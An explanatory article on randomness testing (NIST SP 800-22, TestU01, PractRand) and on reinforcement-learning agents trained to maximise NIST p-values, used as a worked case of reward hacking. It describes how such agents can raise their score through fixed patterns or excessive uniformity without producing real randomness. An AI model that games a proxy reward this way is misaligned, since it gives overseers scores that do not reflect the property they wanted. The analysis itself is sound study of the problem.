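# Training a number generator on randomness tests, and what it shows about reward hacking

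## Random number generators, statistical tests and rewards

A pseudo-random number generator, or generator for short, is an algorithm that turns a short starting value into a long sequence meant to look random. Simulations, lotteries, games and encryption all use long sequences like these, but a program that follows fixed rules can't produce true randomness. Engineers use statistical tests to check how random a generator's output looks. A statistical test calculates a result from a sequence, and the distribution of that result is known for truly random sequences. A result far out in the tail of that distribution counts against the generator.

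Passing a fixed set of tests is evidence of randomness, not proof, though the evidence is good enough for many purposes. That evidence is weaker when someone has optimised a generator to pass the tests. Several research groups have done this by using test results as the reward for a learning system that produces numbers. Their systems show that a learner can reach a high score without having the property its designers wanted the score to measure. AI researchers call this problem reward hacking. It occurs throughout machine learning, but here it can be studied in a small setting where every quantity has an exact definition.

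### A generator on one line

The linear congruential generator, one of the oldest designs, multiplies the current number by a constant a, adds a constant c, and keeps the remainder after division by m:

x → (a·x + c) mod m

With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, a generator that starts from 7 first computes 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves remainder 6 when divided by 16. The next values are 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13 and 4, after which the generator returns to 7 and the sequence repeats. The 7 is the seed, the starting value from which a generator computes its whole output. The state is whatever the generator carries over from one step to the next. Here it is the latest number, which takes four bits to store. The period is the number of steps before the state recurs. Here it is 16, the most that four bits allow.

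Every value from 0 to 15 appears exactly once per cycle, so counting the values reveals no flaw. But the values alternate between odd and even, so their last binary digit repeats 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. The same alternation occurs with m = 2³² and any odd a and c.

A larger state helps, but no generator can pass every test. L'Ecuyer and Simard (2007) show in *TestU01* that a generator with b bits of state can produce at most 2^b different sequences, so when its output is t bits long, with t larger than b, it can reach at most a fraction 2^(b−t) of all strings of that length. The toy generator can produce at most 16 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible 100-bit strings. Every generator therefore fails at least the test that lists all its possible outputs and looks for a match. According to L'Ecuyer and Simard, bad generators fail very simple tests, while good ones fail only tests that are hard to think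 of or impractical to run.

### What "random" can mean

A simulation needs random numbers that are evenly spread. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, single values should cover the interval evenly, successive pairs a square, successive triples a cube, and so on into higher dimensions. A model of traffic or neutron flow doesn't need the next number to be unpredictable. When a generator's formula is linear, designers can compute measures of evenness directly from it, which L'Ecuyer and Simard give as a main reason linear generators are popular.

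Cryptography needs unpredictability, which is much harder to achieve. *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010), the manual for the tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides unpredictability into two requirements. Someone who has seen all the output so far, but not the seed, should be unable to predict the next number or to work out the seed. The toy generator meets neither requirement, since anyone who knows the formula and sees a single output knows the entire state.

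*Statistical Testing of Random Number Generators and Their Improvement Using Randomness Extraction* (Foreman, Yeung and Curchod, 2024) explains how these two demands are related. An attacker has at least as much information as the user, so any pattern the user can detect is also available to the attacker. A generator that fails statistical tests is therefore unfit for cryptography. Passing the tests does not show that a generator is fit, because the attacker may know something about it that no test of its output would reveal.

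Incompressibility differs from both of these because it is a property of a single string, not of the process that produced it. A fair coin gives every string of 16 bits the same probability, 1 in 65,536. Sixteen zeros are therefore as likely as 1100100100001111, as Fourmilab's *HotBits Pseudorandom Generator* page points out, but most people would call the zeros non-random. Algorithmic information theory explains that reaction by defining a string as random if no program much shorter than the string prints it. The theory sharply separates random from non-random infinite sequences, but *Randomness tests* notes that there is no sharp boundary for finite ones. By this standard, no long output of any generator is random, because the algorithm and its seed together form a short program that prints it.

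Fourmilab's second string is the start of the binary expansion of π. The digits of π pass ordinary statistical tests, but they are compressible, because a short program can print them, and predictable to anyone who recognises them. No test of their statistics would reveal either property.

### How a test works, on 100 bits

The simplest NIST test is the frequency test, which compares the number of ones with the number of zeros. Rukhin and colleagues illustrate it with the first 100 binary digits of π, which contain 42 ones and 58 zeros.

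Count each one as +1 and each zero as −1, and add them up: 42 − 58 = −16. For a truly random string the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation √100 = 10. Dropping the sign and dividing by 10 gives the test statistic, 1.6, so the string is 1.6 standard deviations away from perfect balance. The last step turns this into a p-value, which is the probability that a truly random sequence would give a test result at least as extreme as the one observed. The bell curve supplies it:

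p = erfc(1.6 / √2) ≈ 0.11

where erfc, the complementary error function, here measures the area in the two tails of the curve. About 11 in 100 truly random strings would be this lopsided or more so, and nobody would reject a coin on that evidence.

Each test is a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the sequence is random. Before looking at the data, the tester picks a significance level α, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. Rukhin and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.01 as the typical range for α and use 0.01 in their examples, so the π string passes. The significance level is also the rate of false alarms, or type I errors, so at α = 0.01 one truly random sequence in a hundred fails on average.

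A miss, or type II error, occurs when a bad generator passes a test. Misses have no single rate because a sequence can depart from randomness in infinitely many ways. Each kind of departure has its own probability of going undetected by a given test, and for some that probability is 1.

For example, the string 0101… continued to 100 bits has 50 ones and 50 zeros. Counting ones as +1 and zeros as −1, the sum is 0, so the statistic is 0 and the p-value is erfc(0) = 1, the highest possible. The frequency test can't detect the alternating pattern because it ignores the order of the bits.

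Order does enter into the runs test. A run is an unbroken stretch of identical bits, so 0011101 contains four of them: 00, 111, 0 and 1. Let n be the length of the string, q the share of ones and V the number of runs. A random string should have about 2nq(1−q) runs, and the p-value is

p = erfc( |V − 2nq(1−q)| / (2√(2n)·q(1−q)) )

The π string has 52 runs, where about 48.7 would be typical, which gives p ≈ 0.50. The alternating string has 100 runs, where 50 would be typical. For that string, the fraction inside the brackets is 7.07 and the p-value is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³, which corresponds to a deviation of ten standard deviations in a normal distribution.

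So a string can get a perfect score on the frequency test and still fail the runs test. It is also easy to write a string that passes both, such as 0011 repeated 25 times. This string has 50 ones and exactly 50 runs, so both p-values are 1. But the three-bit patterns 000, 111, 010 and 101 never occur in it, while the other four occur 25 times each. The NIST suite's serial test detects this kind of imbalance, and with patterns of length three it gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰.

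### Test batteries

Each test checks for one kind of departure from randomness, so testers run many of them together. A test battery is a fixed collection of these tests, and three batteries dominate the literature on generators.

NIST SP 800-22, described by Rukhin and colleagues, is a suite of 15 tests, several of which split into sub-tests. Besides the frequency, runs and serial tests, it includes tests on the longest run of ones in a block, periodic features in a Fourier transform, the rank of matrices filled with the bits, how often particular short templates occur, and the path of a random walk that steps up for each one and down for each zero. The user supplies a file of bits and chooses the number and length of the sequences to cut it into. A common choice, according to Foreman and colleagues, is 100 sequences of a million bits each, or 12.5 megabytes in total. The suite returns p-values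 for each test and a summary across the sequences.

Some tests can run only on long sequences. The frequency and runs tests need only 100 bits, but the matrix rank test needs 38,912, and Maurer's "universal" test, which measures how far apart identical blocks lie, needs nearly 400,000 even at its smallest setting. A short sequence can therefore be given only a fraction of the tests, and those left out are among the more thorough. In the runs test, if the share of ones is too far from one half, the software skips the calculation and enters a p-value of 0.

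TestU01, a software library by L'Ecuyer and Simard, can call a generator's code directly or read its output from a file. It has tests for streams of bits and for numbers between 0 and 1, grouped into batteries called SmallCrush (10 tests), Crush (96) and BigCrush (106). Each battery produces a set of p-values, and the summary prints only those outside the range from 0.001 to 0.999. The documentation of OpenRAND, a library of generators, reproduces a BigCrush report for a generator called Philox. The run took over four and a half hours of computing and produced 160 statistics, of which the summary listed one, with p = 0.9994. OpenRAND's developers treat that as nothing unusual. This is reasonable because each statistic has a 0.2% chance of landing outside the range by luck, so if the 160 were independent, more than a quarter of all runs on a perfect source would list at least one.

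PractRand tests a continuous stream of a generator's output. It runs its tests on a sample, then doubles the sample and runs them again, until the generator fails or the tester stops it. It grades results with labels such as "unusual" and "suspicious", and declares failure only when a p-value is within 10⁻¹¹ of 0 or 1. This strict threshold still catches many flaws because so much data is available. *Testing RNGs with PractRand* (Cook, 2017) reports that a simple linear congruential generator that had done fairly well on the NIST suite failed PractRand after 64 megabytes and 2.9 seconds, with several p-values printed as 0. One of the failed tests used only the lowest bit of each 32-bit number.

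The batteries also differ on what a tester should do with a doubtful result. Rukhin and colleagues fix the significance level in advance, as statistics textbooks teach. L'Ecuyer and Simard think this suits experiments with a small, fixed sample, but not generators, which can easily produce more data. If a test gives p = 0.002, the tester can repeat it on fresh output or enlarge the sample. A real defect will usually still show up, unlike an accident of chance. Once a generator begins to fail decisively, its p-value tends to approach 0 or 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows.

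### Why a good generator's p-values are uniform

Higher p-values do not mean that a generator as a whole is better, which can be shown in two lines of algebra. P-values are easy to misread as marks out of 1, and Rukhin and colleagues encourage this in the manual when they write that a sequence with a p-value of 1 appears to have perfect randomness.

Suppose the statistic Y has a continuous distribution, and let F(y) be the probability that a truly random sequence gives a value of at most y. The p-value is then p = 1 − F(Y). For any number u between 0 and 1, p is at most u exactly when F(Y) is at least 1 − u, which happens with probability u. The p-values of a truly random source are therefore uniform between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. 1% of them fall below 0.01, and 10% fall below 0.1. George Marsaglia's Diehard, an earlier battery of tests, printed a warning to users to expect occasional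 extreme p-values for this reason, and the Fourmilab page reproduces it.

A generator whose p-values are all near 1 is therefore as suspect as one whose p-values are all near 0. L'Ecuyer and Simard describe p-values close to 1 as a sign, in certain tests, of excessive uniformity, meaning output more even than chance would make it. For example, an alternating string of 100 bits has exactly 50 ones, as do about 8% of truly random strings of that length. One such string is no cause for alarm, but a generator that produces only strings with 50 ones is broken.

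To catch this sort of thing, testers apply a second-level test, which asks whether the p-values from many sequences are themselves spread as they should be. The NIST suite has two. The first counts passes. With 1,000 sequences and α = 0.01, a random source should pass about 990 times, and the manual allows three standard deviations of leeway:

0.99 ± 3·√(0.99 × 0.01 / 1,000) = 0.99 ± 0.0094

The lower end is 0.9806, so at least 981 of the 1,000 sequences should pass. The upper end is 0.9994, which, taken literally, rules out all 1,000 passing. Rukhin and colleagues describe the interval only as a minimum, but the upper end is useful too, because all 1,000 sequences from a truly random source would pass only about once in 23,000 attempts.

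The other second-level test sorts the p-values into ten equal bins, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, and checks whether the bins fill evenly. With 1,000 sequences, each bin should hold about 100. For each bin, the test squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. A random source gives a total of around 9. A generator whose p-values all landed in the top bin would give 9,000 (8,100 from that bin and 100 from each of the other nine), even though every sequence had passed. Under the manual's rules, the test needs at least 55 sequences, and the generator is rejected if the p-value of this total is below 0.0001.

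Cutting the output into pieces can also reveal faults that a test of the whole sequence can miss. L'Ecuyer and Simard give the extreme example of a generator that counts upwards from 0 to 1 in about two billion tiny steps. Its values are perfectly even over the full sequence, but over any short stretch they bunch together in a small part of the interval, which a test repeated on separate stretches detects immediately.

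Second-level tests can reject a good generator because real p-values are only approximately uniform. A string of 100 bits can have only a whole number of ones, so the frequency statistic takes discrete values, but the test approximates its distribution with a continuous bell curve. For the π string, this approximation gives a probability of 0.11, while the exact value is about 0.13. Longer sequences shrink the error without removing it, and a second-level test on enough sequences will eventually detect it and reject the generator. Haramoto (2019), in *Study on upper limit of sample size for a two-level test*, calculated how many sequences can be used before this becomes likely. For the longest-run test on sequences of a million bits, about 21,000 sequences are safe and 235,000 are risky. He then tried both sizes on two generators with good reputations, the Mersenne Twister and one built from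 the SHA-1 hash function, with five seeds each. Neither generator failed at the smaller size, but each failed on three of the five seeds at the larger size.

In *More Powerful and Reliable Second-level Statistical Randomness Tests for NIST SP 800-22*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2016) showed that the opposite flaw also exists. In tests based on the binomial distribution, a sequence can pass the second-level check and still have the kind of defect the test is meant to detect. They proposed using a different quantity, the Q-value, in the second-level check, and with it found defects in several generators that the original suite had passed at the same settings.

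### Failing a test by luck, and failing it by mistake

Even a perfect random source will fail a test if you run enough of them. NIST treats data as random only if they pass every test, but Sýs, Říha and colleagues (2015), in *On the interpretation of results from the NIST statistical test suite*, put the probability that truly random data fail at least one at 80%, counting sub-tests. A rough calculation gives the same figure. Rukhin and colleagues counted 161 separate results in their study of how the tests overlap. If the results were independent and each had a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶¹, or about 80%. The match is partly luck, because the results are not independent. A string with too many ones, for example, will affect several tests at once.

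In such a case, NIST advises analysing further samples. Sýs and colleagues wanted a rule that works without extra samples, so they ran the suite on 819,200 sequences (100 gigabytes) from a physical generator based on quantum effects. They concluded that at α = 0.01, data can still count as random with up to six failed tests. They also recommended reducing the allowed deviation in the share of passes from 3 standard deviations to 2.6, which would raise the minimum in the earlier example from 981 passes to 982.

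Another remedy is to make each test more lenient. *Randomness Testing* argues for the Šidák correction, which sets the significance level of each test so that the battery has the desired overall false-alarm rate. For 161 independent tests and an overall rate of 1%, each test would use a level of about 0.00006. The correction assumes that the tests are independent, which the NIST tests are not, and more lenient tests also miss more flaws. With or without the correction, a good generator can't be expected to pass every test every time, and a single failure is weak evidence of a flaw.

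Some failures come from errors in the test suite itself. Kowalska, Fogliano and Garcia Coello (2022), in *On the revision of NIST 800-22 Test Suites*, found one while testing a quantum generator at their company, Crypta Labs. Their data kept failing the overlapping template test, which counts occurrences of a run of ones. They ran the same test on three other high-quality sources, including a NIST-approved generator. Each of the four sources passed on only 72 to 77 of 100 sequences of 80 million bits, when the minimum was 95. NIST had earlier corrected the probabilities used in this test, but a few lines of code recalculated them with the old formula and overwrote the correction. With that recalculation disabled, the same sources passed 99 or 100 times. The error has little effect on sequences of around a million bits, but shows up on much longer ones.

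*Testing the Tests* (Riesinger and Fuß, 2025) systematically reviews the manual and the reference code, to support the revision of the suite that NIST decided on in 2022. It documents imprecise probability constants, inconsistent test descriptions, worked examples with wrong results, and bugs in the program. A careful reader can find errors in the manual without specialist knowledge. For example, the runs test requires the share of ones to be within 2/√n of one half. For 100 bits this margin is 0.2, but the worked example prints 0.02. Had the software used that figure, the π string, in which the share of ones is 0.42, would have failed the precondition and scored 0 instead of 0.50.

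Dieharder, the successor to Marsaglia's battery, has the same problem as NIST's suite. In *A Bad Day to Die Hard*, Matyas, Sýs and colleagues (2021) ran it on 8 terabytes of quantum-generated data and found that more than half of its 110 individual tests gave non-uniform p-values. These inaccuracies hardly matter when checking a generator for gross defects, because such defects produce p-values like 10⁻²³. They matter more when the p-value itself is the quantity of interest, as when a program learns from it.

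### Agents, rewards and proxies

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts step by step and receives a number, the reward, for what it does. Its policy is the rule, here a neural network, by which it chooses its next action. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely. Designers often cannot measure the property they want, so they train the agent on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for that property. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. In machine learning, this takes the form of reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the proxy reward without having the intended property. Reward hacking requires no cunning from the agent, because training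 reinforces whatever scored well, whether or not the designers would approve.

Suppose an agent writes 100 bits and receives the p-value of the frequency test as its reward. A fair coin would earn about 0.5 on average, but a policy that always writes 0101… earns 1 every time, so training favours that policy. If the designers notice and average in the p-value of the runs test, 0011… earns 1 on both. True randomness scores worse than these fixed patterns because its p-values are uniformly distributed, and the low ones reduce its average reward. Bugs in the test program also affect what the agent learns, since the reward comes from the program as it runs, not as the manual describes it.

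Designers of generators knew to avoid this approach long before anyone trained a neural network on randomness tests. L'Ecuyer and Simard wrote in 2007 that good generators do not come from trying arbitrary algorithms until one passes all the tests. The design should begin with a mathematical analysis of the period and of how evenly successive values fill the space. Testing should come afterwards, to check a design that there are already reasons to trust.

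A check of that kind needs held-out tests, which are tests that played no part in designing, selecting or training the generator. A procedure that tells a generator's output from true randomness better than chance is called a distinguisher, a term with a precise definition in cryptography. For an agent trained on the frequency and runs tests, the serial test with three-bit patterns is held out, and it is an excellent distinguisher for the policy that writes 0011…. Once the designers add the serial test to the reward, it is no longer held out. Repeating the block 00010111 thirteen times gives 104 bits that contain every three-bit pattern equally often and score 1 on all three tests.

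## Turning test results into a reward

A generator starts from a seed and moves from one state to the next by a rule. In *Pseudo Random Number Generation*, Pasqualini and Parton (2019) compared this to an agent making a series of decisions, so that a good generator corresponds to a good strategy. They proposed using reinforcement learning to find the strategy, with the results of the NIST suite as the reward. As far as they knew, nobody had built a generator this way before.

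### Editing a sequence step by step

In the most obvious design, the agent produces one number at a time and sees only the latest one. This violates a standard assumption of reinforcement learning theory, that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future, because the reward depends on the whole sequence. Showing the agent the entire sequence so far would satisfy the assumption, but the number of possible states would double with every added bit.

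Pasqualini and Parton fixed the length instead. The agent starts with a complete sequence in which every number equals the seed, then changes it piece by piece. The episode ends after T steps, and the sequence at that point is the output.

They illustrate this with three numbers and a seed of 0, so the agent starts at [0, 0, 0]. It adds 1 to the last number, which gives [0, 0, 1], then subtracts 1 from the first, which gives [−1, 0, 1], and so on until it stops at, say, [−7, 3, 10]. In effect it walks through a three-dimensional grid. With N numbers the grid has N dimensions, and training should lead the agent towards points that score highly on the tests.

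In this version, the decimal formulation, each number lies between −128 and 127 and takes eight bits. At each step the agent adds 1 to a number, subtracts 1 from a number or passes, so ten numbers need only 21 actions. But episodes often ended close to where they had started. The researchers attributed this to the scarcity of good sequences, since an agent that has never reached one has nothing to learn from. The small steps probably also contributed, because in the 30 steps allowed, ten numbers can move by only 3 each on average.

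In the binary formulation, the agent picks any bit and sets it to 0 or 1. One action can now change a number by as much as 128, and the final sequence no longer stays close to the initial one. But there are two possible actions for each bit, which makes 160 for an 80-bit sequence and 400 for a 200-bit one.

Both formulations produce a sequence of fixed length, but a generator has to supply numbers for as long as the user wants them. Pasqualini and Parton therefore treat each finished sequence as one period and join the outputs of successive episodes. The policy chooses actions at random, according to probabilities it assigns, so successive episodes usually produce different sequences. They call the result a generator with a "variable period". The reward scores each sequence separately, so training doesn't check how well the sequences fit together. Pasqualini and Parton leave a better way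 of joining them to future work.

### The reward formula

A software package called NistRng runs the tests and works out which of them a sequence is long enough for. If k tests can run on a sequence S, its average NIST score is

avg(S) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_k) / k

where each v is the p-value of one test, or 0 if the sequence fails that test. When a test returns several p-values, their average counts as one value. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

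If only the frequency and runs tests count, the 100-bit string of π's digits from the previous section scores about 0.3, because its p-values are 0.11 and 0.50. The alternating 100-bit string scores 0.5, because it has a p-value of 1 on the frequency test and gets zero for failing the runs test. Giving zero for a failed test lowers the reward very little, because at a significance level of 0.01, a failed test with a single p-value would have added less than 0.01 to the sum. The reward is therefore almost exactly the mean p-value.

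The shortest sequences in these experiments have 80 bits. Under the NIST manual's rules, even the least demanding tests need more than that, so NistRng evidently applies looser limits.

The researchers tried two payment schedules. In one, the agent receives the score of the current sequence at every step:

R_t = avg(S_t) for every t from 0 to T

In the other, it receives nothing until the end:

R_t = avg(S_T) if t = T, and 0 otherwise

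Rewarding the agent at every step was meant to make training more stable by drawing it towards good sequences that have other good sequences nearby. But an agent can collect high rewards along the way and still finish on a bad sequence, and only the final sequence is used. Rewarding the agent only at the end targets exactly what the designers want to maximise, but it makes learning harder, because an agent that receives a single number after a hundred changes can't tell which changes deserve the credit. This credit assignment problem gets worse as episodes get longer.

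The discount factor γ matters here too. It sets how much future rewards count, because the agent learns to maximise

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Pasqualini and Parton used a discount factor of γ = 0.6 for the runs with a reward at every step, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its value. For the runs with a reward at the end, they used 0.99. Over a 100-step episode, the final reward then counts for about 37% of its value at the agent's first move, whereas with 0.6 it would count for practically nothing.

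### Which runs learned

The experiments compared three learning algorithms. Dueling Double DQN, a form of deep Q-learning, estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring, and gradually comes to favour the best one. Vanilla policy gradient (VPG) skips those estimates as a guide to action and adjusts the policy directly, making actions more likely if they led to high rewards. In its simplest form, it moves the network's parameters in the direction

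E[ G · Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to action a_t in state s_t, and E is the average over many episodes. With payment only at the end, every action in an episode is pushed up in proportion to the same final score, apart from the discount. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) works on the same principle but limits how far the policy can move in one update, so that a single bad step doesn't ruin what the agent has learned.

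| Sequence | Reward paid | Steps per episode | Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 decimal numbers | every step | 30 | Dueling Double DQN | upward trend, very unstable |
| 10 decimal numbers | every step | 30 | VPG | more stable, faster and better |
| 80 bits | every step | 20 | VPG | unstable, unsatisfactory |
| 80 bits | at the end | 100 | VPG and PPO | both learned consistently |
| 200 bits | at the end | 100 | VPG | learned in some runs only |
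| 200 bits | at the end | 100 | PPO | smoother training, but often slower or with a worse final score |

The researchers did not test deep Q-learning on 80 bits with a reward at every step because it could not handle 160 actions. In the peer-reviewed version, *Pseudo Random Number Generation* (2020), Pasqualini and Parton report that only the policy gradient algorithms solved the task without great instability. They also dropped the decimal formulation and concluded that giving the reward at the end works better.

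The runs in the table are weak evidence for that conclusion, because they differed in more than the timing of the reward. On 80 bits, the VPG agent rewarded at the end had 100 steps instead of 20, a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.6, and a policy learning rate ten times as high. The number of steps alone could explain why the agent rewarded at every step failed. With a seed of 0, it starts from 80 zeros and can write at most 20 ones in 20 steps. Even with 20 ones, the string fails the frequency test, the simplest in the suite, with a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻⁶, so this agent could not have passed that test however well it learned.

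The successful runs on 80 bits reached an average score above 0.33, the average for 1,000 80-bit sequences from the standard uniform generator in the Python library NumPy. For 200 bits, the NumPy reference value was 0.35. Pasqualini and Parton called the higher score "a very interesting result", although true randomness does not maximise a mean p-value.

They printed three outputs of one trained generator, all from the seed 0, with scores of 0.24, 0.57 and 0.16. The highest-scoring output was

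22, −113, 34, −111, 44, 42, 63, 114, −63, −41

The second number here is −113, and in the other two outputs it is −112 and −111. Three sequences of ten truly random numbers would have a match this close at some position only about once in 350 tries. Patterns spotted after the fact tend to look rarer than they are, and three outputs are very few, but the match suggests that the agent had learned to favour certain values in certain positions.

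These generators are also large for what they produce. The networks rewarded at the end had six layers of 4,096 neurons, or more than 80 million weights, to produce 80 bits, while a linear congruential generator needs three constants.

### Appending bits instead of editing them

The number of possible actions was the main obstacle to longer sequences. A sequence of 1,000 bits is short for a generator, but the binary formulation requires 2,000 possible actions to produce it, far too many for an agent to explore. In *Pseudo Random Number Generation through Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pasqualini and Parton (2020) therefore had the agent write the sequence from left to right, adding a block of N bits at each step and seeing only the block it had just written.

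With N = 3 there are eight possible blocks, so the agent has eight actions. If the sequence starts with 001 and the agent chooses 111, the sequence becomes 001111, but the agent sees only 111. If it then chooses 101, the sequence becomes 001111101. After T steps the agent has written T × N bits. The number of actions, 2^N, no longer depends on the length of the sequence, because the designers can lengthen the sequence by adding steps.

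Without memory, an agent that observes only the last block could not balance it against earlier ones. The designers therefore used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of neural network that passes an internal state from each step to the next. In principle, that state can hold any information the agent needs about the hidden part of the sequence, such as a surplus of ones. The reward is the average NIST score of the finished sequence, given at the end as before. The algorithm is PPO with γ = 1, so the agent maximises its expected final score.

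All the reported runs had 100 steps. The agent failed to learn with N = 2 (200 bits). The researchers had no clear explanation, but suggested that two bits may be too little input for the network, or that the cause may be the known difficulty of training recurrent networks. Training succeeded with N = 5 (500 bits) and N = 10 (1,000 bits). Three 1,000-bit outputs of one trained agent scored 0.40, 0.43 and 0.53.

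For comparison, the researchers retrained the earlier bit-editing agent with PPO on 80, 200 and 400 bits. They also trained a variant they called the "wanderer", which cannot set a bit to the value it already has, so every step changes the sequence. The wanderer did slightly better than the plain agent on 80 bits and much better on 200 and 400.

The limit on steps may explain much of that gap. In each of these runs, the agent had half as many steps as there were bits, and the sequence started with all its bits equal. If they are all zeros, the agent must write at least 29 ones in 40 steps to pass the frequency test at the 0.01 level on 80 bits, 82 in 100 steps on 200 bits, and 175 in 200 steps on 400 bits. The longer the sequence, the smaller the share of its steps the agent can waste, and the wanderer's rule prevents one kind of waste. The earlier runs on 200 bits also had 100 steps, which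 may be one reason they succeeded only some of the time.

The appending agent with 500 bits scored far higher than the plain editing agent with 200, and somewhat higher than the wanderer with 200. With 1,000 bits, it scored far higher than the plain agent with 400, and about the same as the wanderer. Pasqualini and Parton present this as better scores on longer sequences, but the scores are not quite comparable because longer sequences can qualify for more of the tests. Even the NumPy generator's average score rose from 0.33 at 80 bits to 0.35 at 200.

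They also compared agents that act at random, to find out whether the new task was easier regardless of the learning algorithm. At every length, the random agent scored higher when it appended bits than when it edited them, so they concluded that appending is the better formulation. But an agent that appends blocks at random, each with equal probability, writes a random string, while one that makes 100 random edits to 200 zeros leaves only about 39 ones. The comparison therefore shows mainly that random bits pass more randomness tests than a string that is mostly zeros. An appending agent whose initial probabilities are roughly equal also produces nearly random output before any training, and can raise its average score only by moving away from random output.

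The new design also limited block size and episode length. Each extra bit in a block doubles the number of actions, from 1,024 at N = 10 to 2,048 at N = 11, and the researchers found anything above 10 unfeasible. They also could not train the agent with 200 steps per episode. In recurrent networks, the training signal fades as it passes back through many steps, and giving only one reward at the end makes this worse. They estimated the practical limit at about 1,000 bits per episode. A million-bit sequence, a common length for the NIST suite, would require joining the output of a thousand episodes.

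### More memory, and other things to reward

Park, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical Pseudo-Random Number Generator Using Reinforcement Learning*, tried to extend the agent's memory. Their system takes the features that an LSTM extracts at successive steps and arranges them as an image. A convolutional network, the kind usually used to recognise objects in photographs, then looks for patterns in the image. The aim is to preserve information that the LSTM alone would lose. In tests on 800-bit sequences, their generator averaged 0.509, against 0.470 for the method they compared it with. The best values were 0.522 and 0.486. The gains are modest, and the sequences are shorter than the 1,000 bits that the appending agent had already reached.

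Another option is to replace the test results with a different measure of randomness. Almardeny, Benavoli and colleagues (2023), in *A Reinforcement Learning System for Generating Instantaneous Quality Random Sequences*, used a generalised form of entropy. The best-known form, Shannon entropy, is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of the i-th pattern in the sequence. It is highest when all patterns are equally common. Their agent uses "upside-down" reinforcement learning, in which the desired result is one of the network's inputs, a command, and the network learns which actions produce the result that the command specifies. The system derives its commands from the entropy measure and so steers the agent while it is writing, without waiting for a verdict on the finished sequence.

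They then compared the output with that of three established generators on a wide range of tests that had not been used in training, and judged the system a promising candidate for many applications. But an entropy score is also a proxy, and depends on which patterns it counts. For single bits, the alternating string 0101… has the highest possible Shannon entropy, 1 bit. The flaw appears only when the formula is applied to overlapping pairs. Only two of the four possible pairs occur, 01 and 10, so the entropy is about 1 bit out of a possible 2.

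Automated searches for generators are older than any of these systems. Hernandez and Seznec's *On the Design of State-of-the-Art Pseudorandom Number Generators* (2004) already called evolving generators by computer a classical problem. Recent work uses newer kinds of network, but not always with the tests as the objective. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025), for example, used the NIST suite only to check the output of a trained network, which passed 11 of the 15 tests.

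*LLM-Guided Evolutionary Program Synthesis for Quasi-Monte Carlo Design* (2025) describes a search in which a large language model writes and revises programs, and an evolutionary procedure keeps the ones that score best. The programs produce points for quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random points with points that cover a space as evenly as possible. One of the scores is star discrepancy, the largest difference between the share of points inside a box and the box's volume, across all boxes with one corner at the origin. The search rediscovered the known best arrangements for small sets of points in two dimensions, and improved on the best published arrangements for sets of 30 points or more.

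The proxy problem is much smaller in this search than it is for the NIST-trained agents. Users of quasi-Monte Carlo methods want evenness, and star discrepancy measures it over all such boxes, not just a sample. A point set with a very low score has the property its designers wanted, even though it would be far too regular to look random.

### The case for learned generators

One of the four advantages Pasqualini and Parton claim for their approach is that it needs no training data. The agent does not imitate an existing generator or random sequence, so they say it always produces a new algorithm and may find solutions that no human designer would think of. The agent never sees an example of a random sequence, but everything it learns about randomness comes from the NIST tests, which reflect their designers' choices about which patterns to look for.

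Another advantage is that each training run is likely to produce a different generator, and changing the algorithm or its settings adds more variety. The drawback is that good results for one trained generator are little evidence about the next, so each would have to be tested separately. There is also no formula for calculating the period or the evenness of the output, as there is for a linear generator.

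They also present it as a novelty that one seed can lead to many different outputs, which makes the generator non-deterministic. This conflicts with the usual definition, which Pasqualini and Parton give in their later paper, that a pseudo-random generator always produces the same sequence from the same input. Researchers rely on this property to repeat simulations exactly. The outputs vary because the network supplies only probabilities, and the program must draw a random number, normally from a conventional generator, to choose each action. Anyone who also fixes that generator's seed will get the same output every time. The learned policy therefore only transforms another generator's random numbers.

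The researchers' last claim is that a neural network could make the generator more secure for cryptography, because it is a black box whose inner workings offer no insight to a human reader. But cryptographers generally follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should remain secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. An attacker who obtains a copy of the network can run it without understanding it, and one who has only the output can still look for patterns there. The opacity also hampers the designers, because they can't prove anything about a rule they can't read.

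The researchers seem to have hesitated over this point. The peer-reviewed version of 2020 still lists the black box as a "nice property" but omits the remark about security. The remark reappears, with the word "potentially", in Pasqualini's doctoral thesis, *Real World Problems through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Pasqualini writes that the generators can't yet compete with conventional ones in production, and describes the results as "very far from finding a solution employable in practice". He says that giving a single reward at the end of each episode significantly limits the length of the period, and that the generators will need to support many more seeds, which make training less stable.

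## Reading the trained generators' scores

Pasqualini and Parton took their agents' lead over NumPy, which averaged 0.33 on 80-bit sequences, as a sign of better random numbers. They listed better output among their future aims, by which they meant a higher average NIST score. The lead could also mean that the agents had passed the point where higher scores go with more randomness, and that their output was becoming less random as their scores rose.

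### What a random source scores

Since ideal p-values are uniform and the reward counts those below 0.01 as zero, each test contributes on average

∫ p dp, from 0.01 to 1, = (1 − 0.0001) / 2 = 0.49995

Averaging over several tests doesn't change this figure, even if their results are correlated, so a truly random source has an expected score of about 0.5 on ideal tests.

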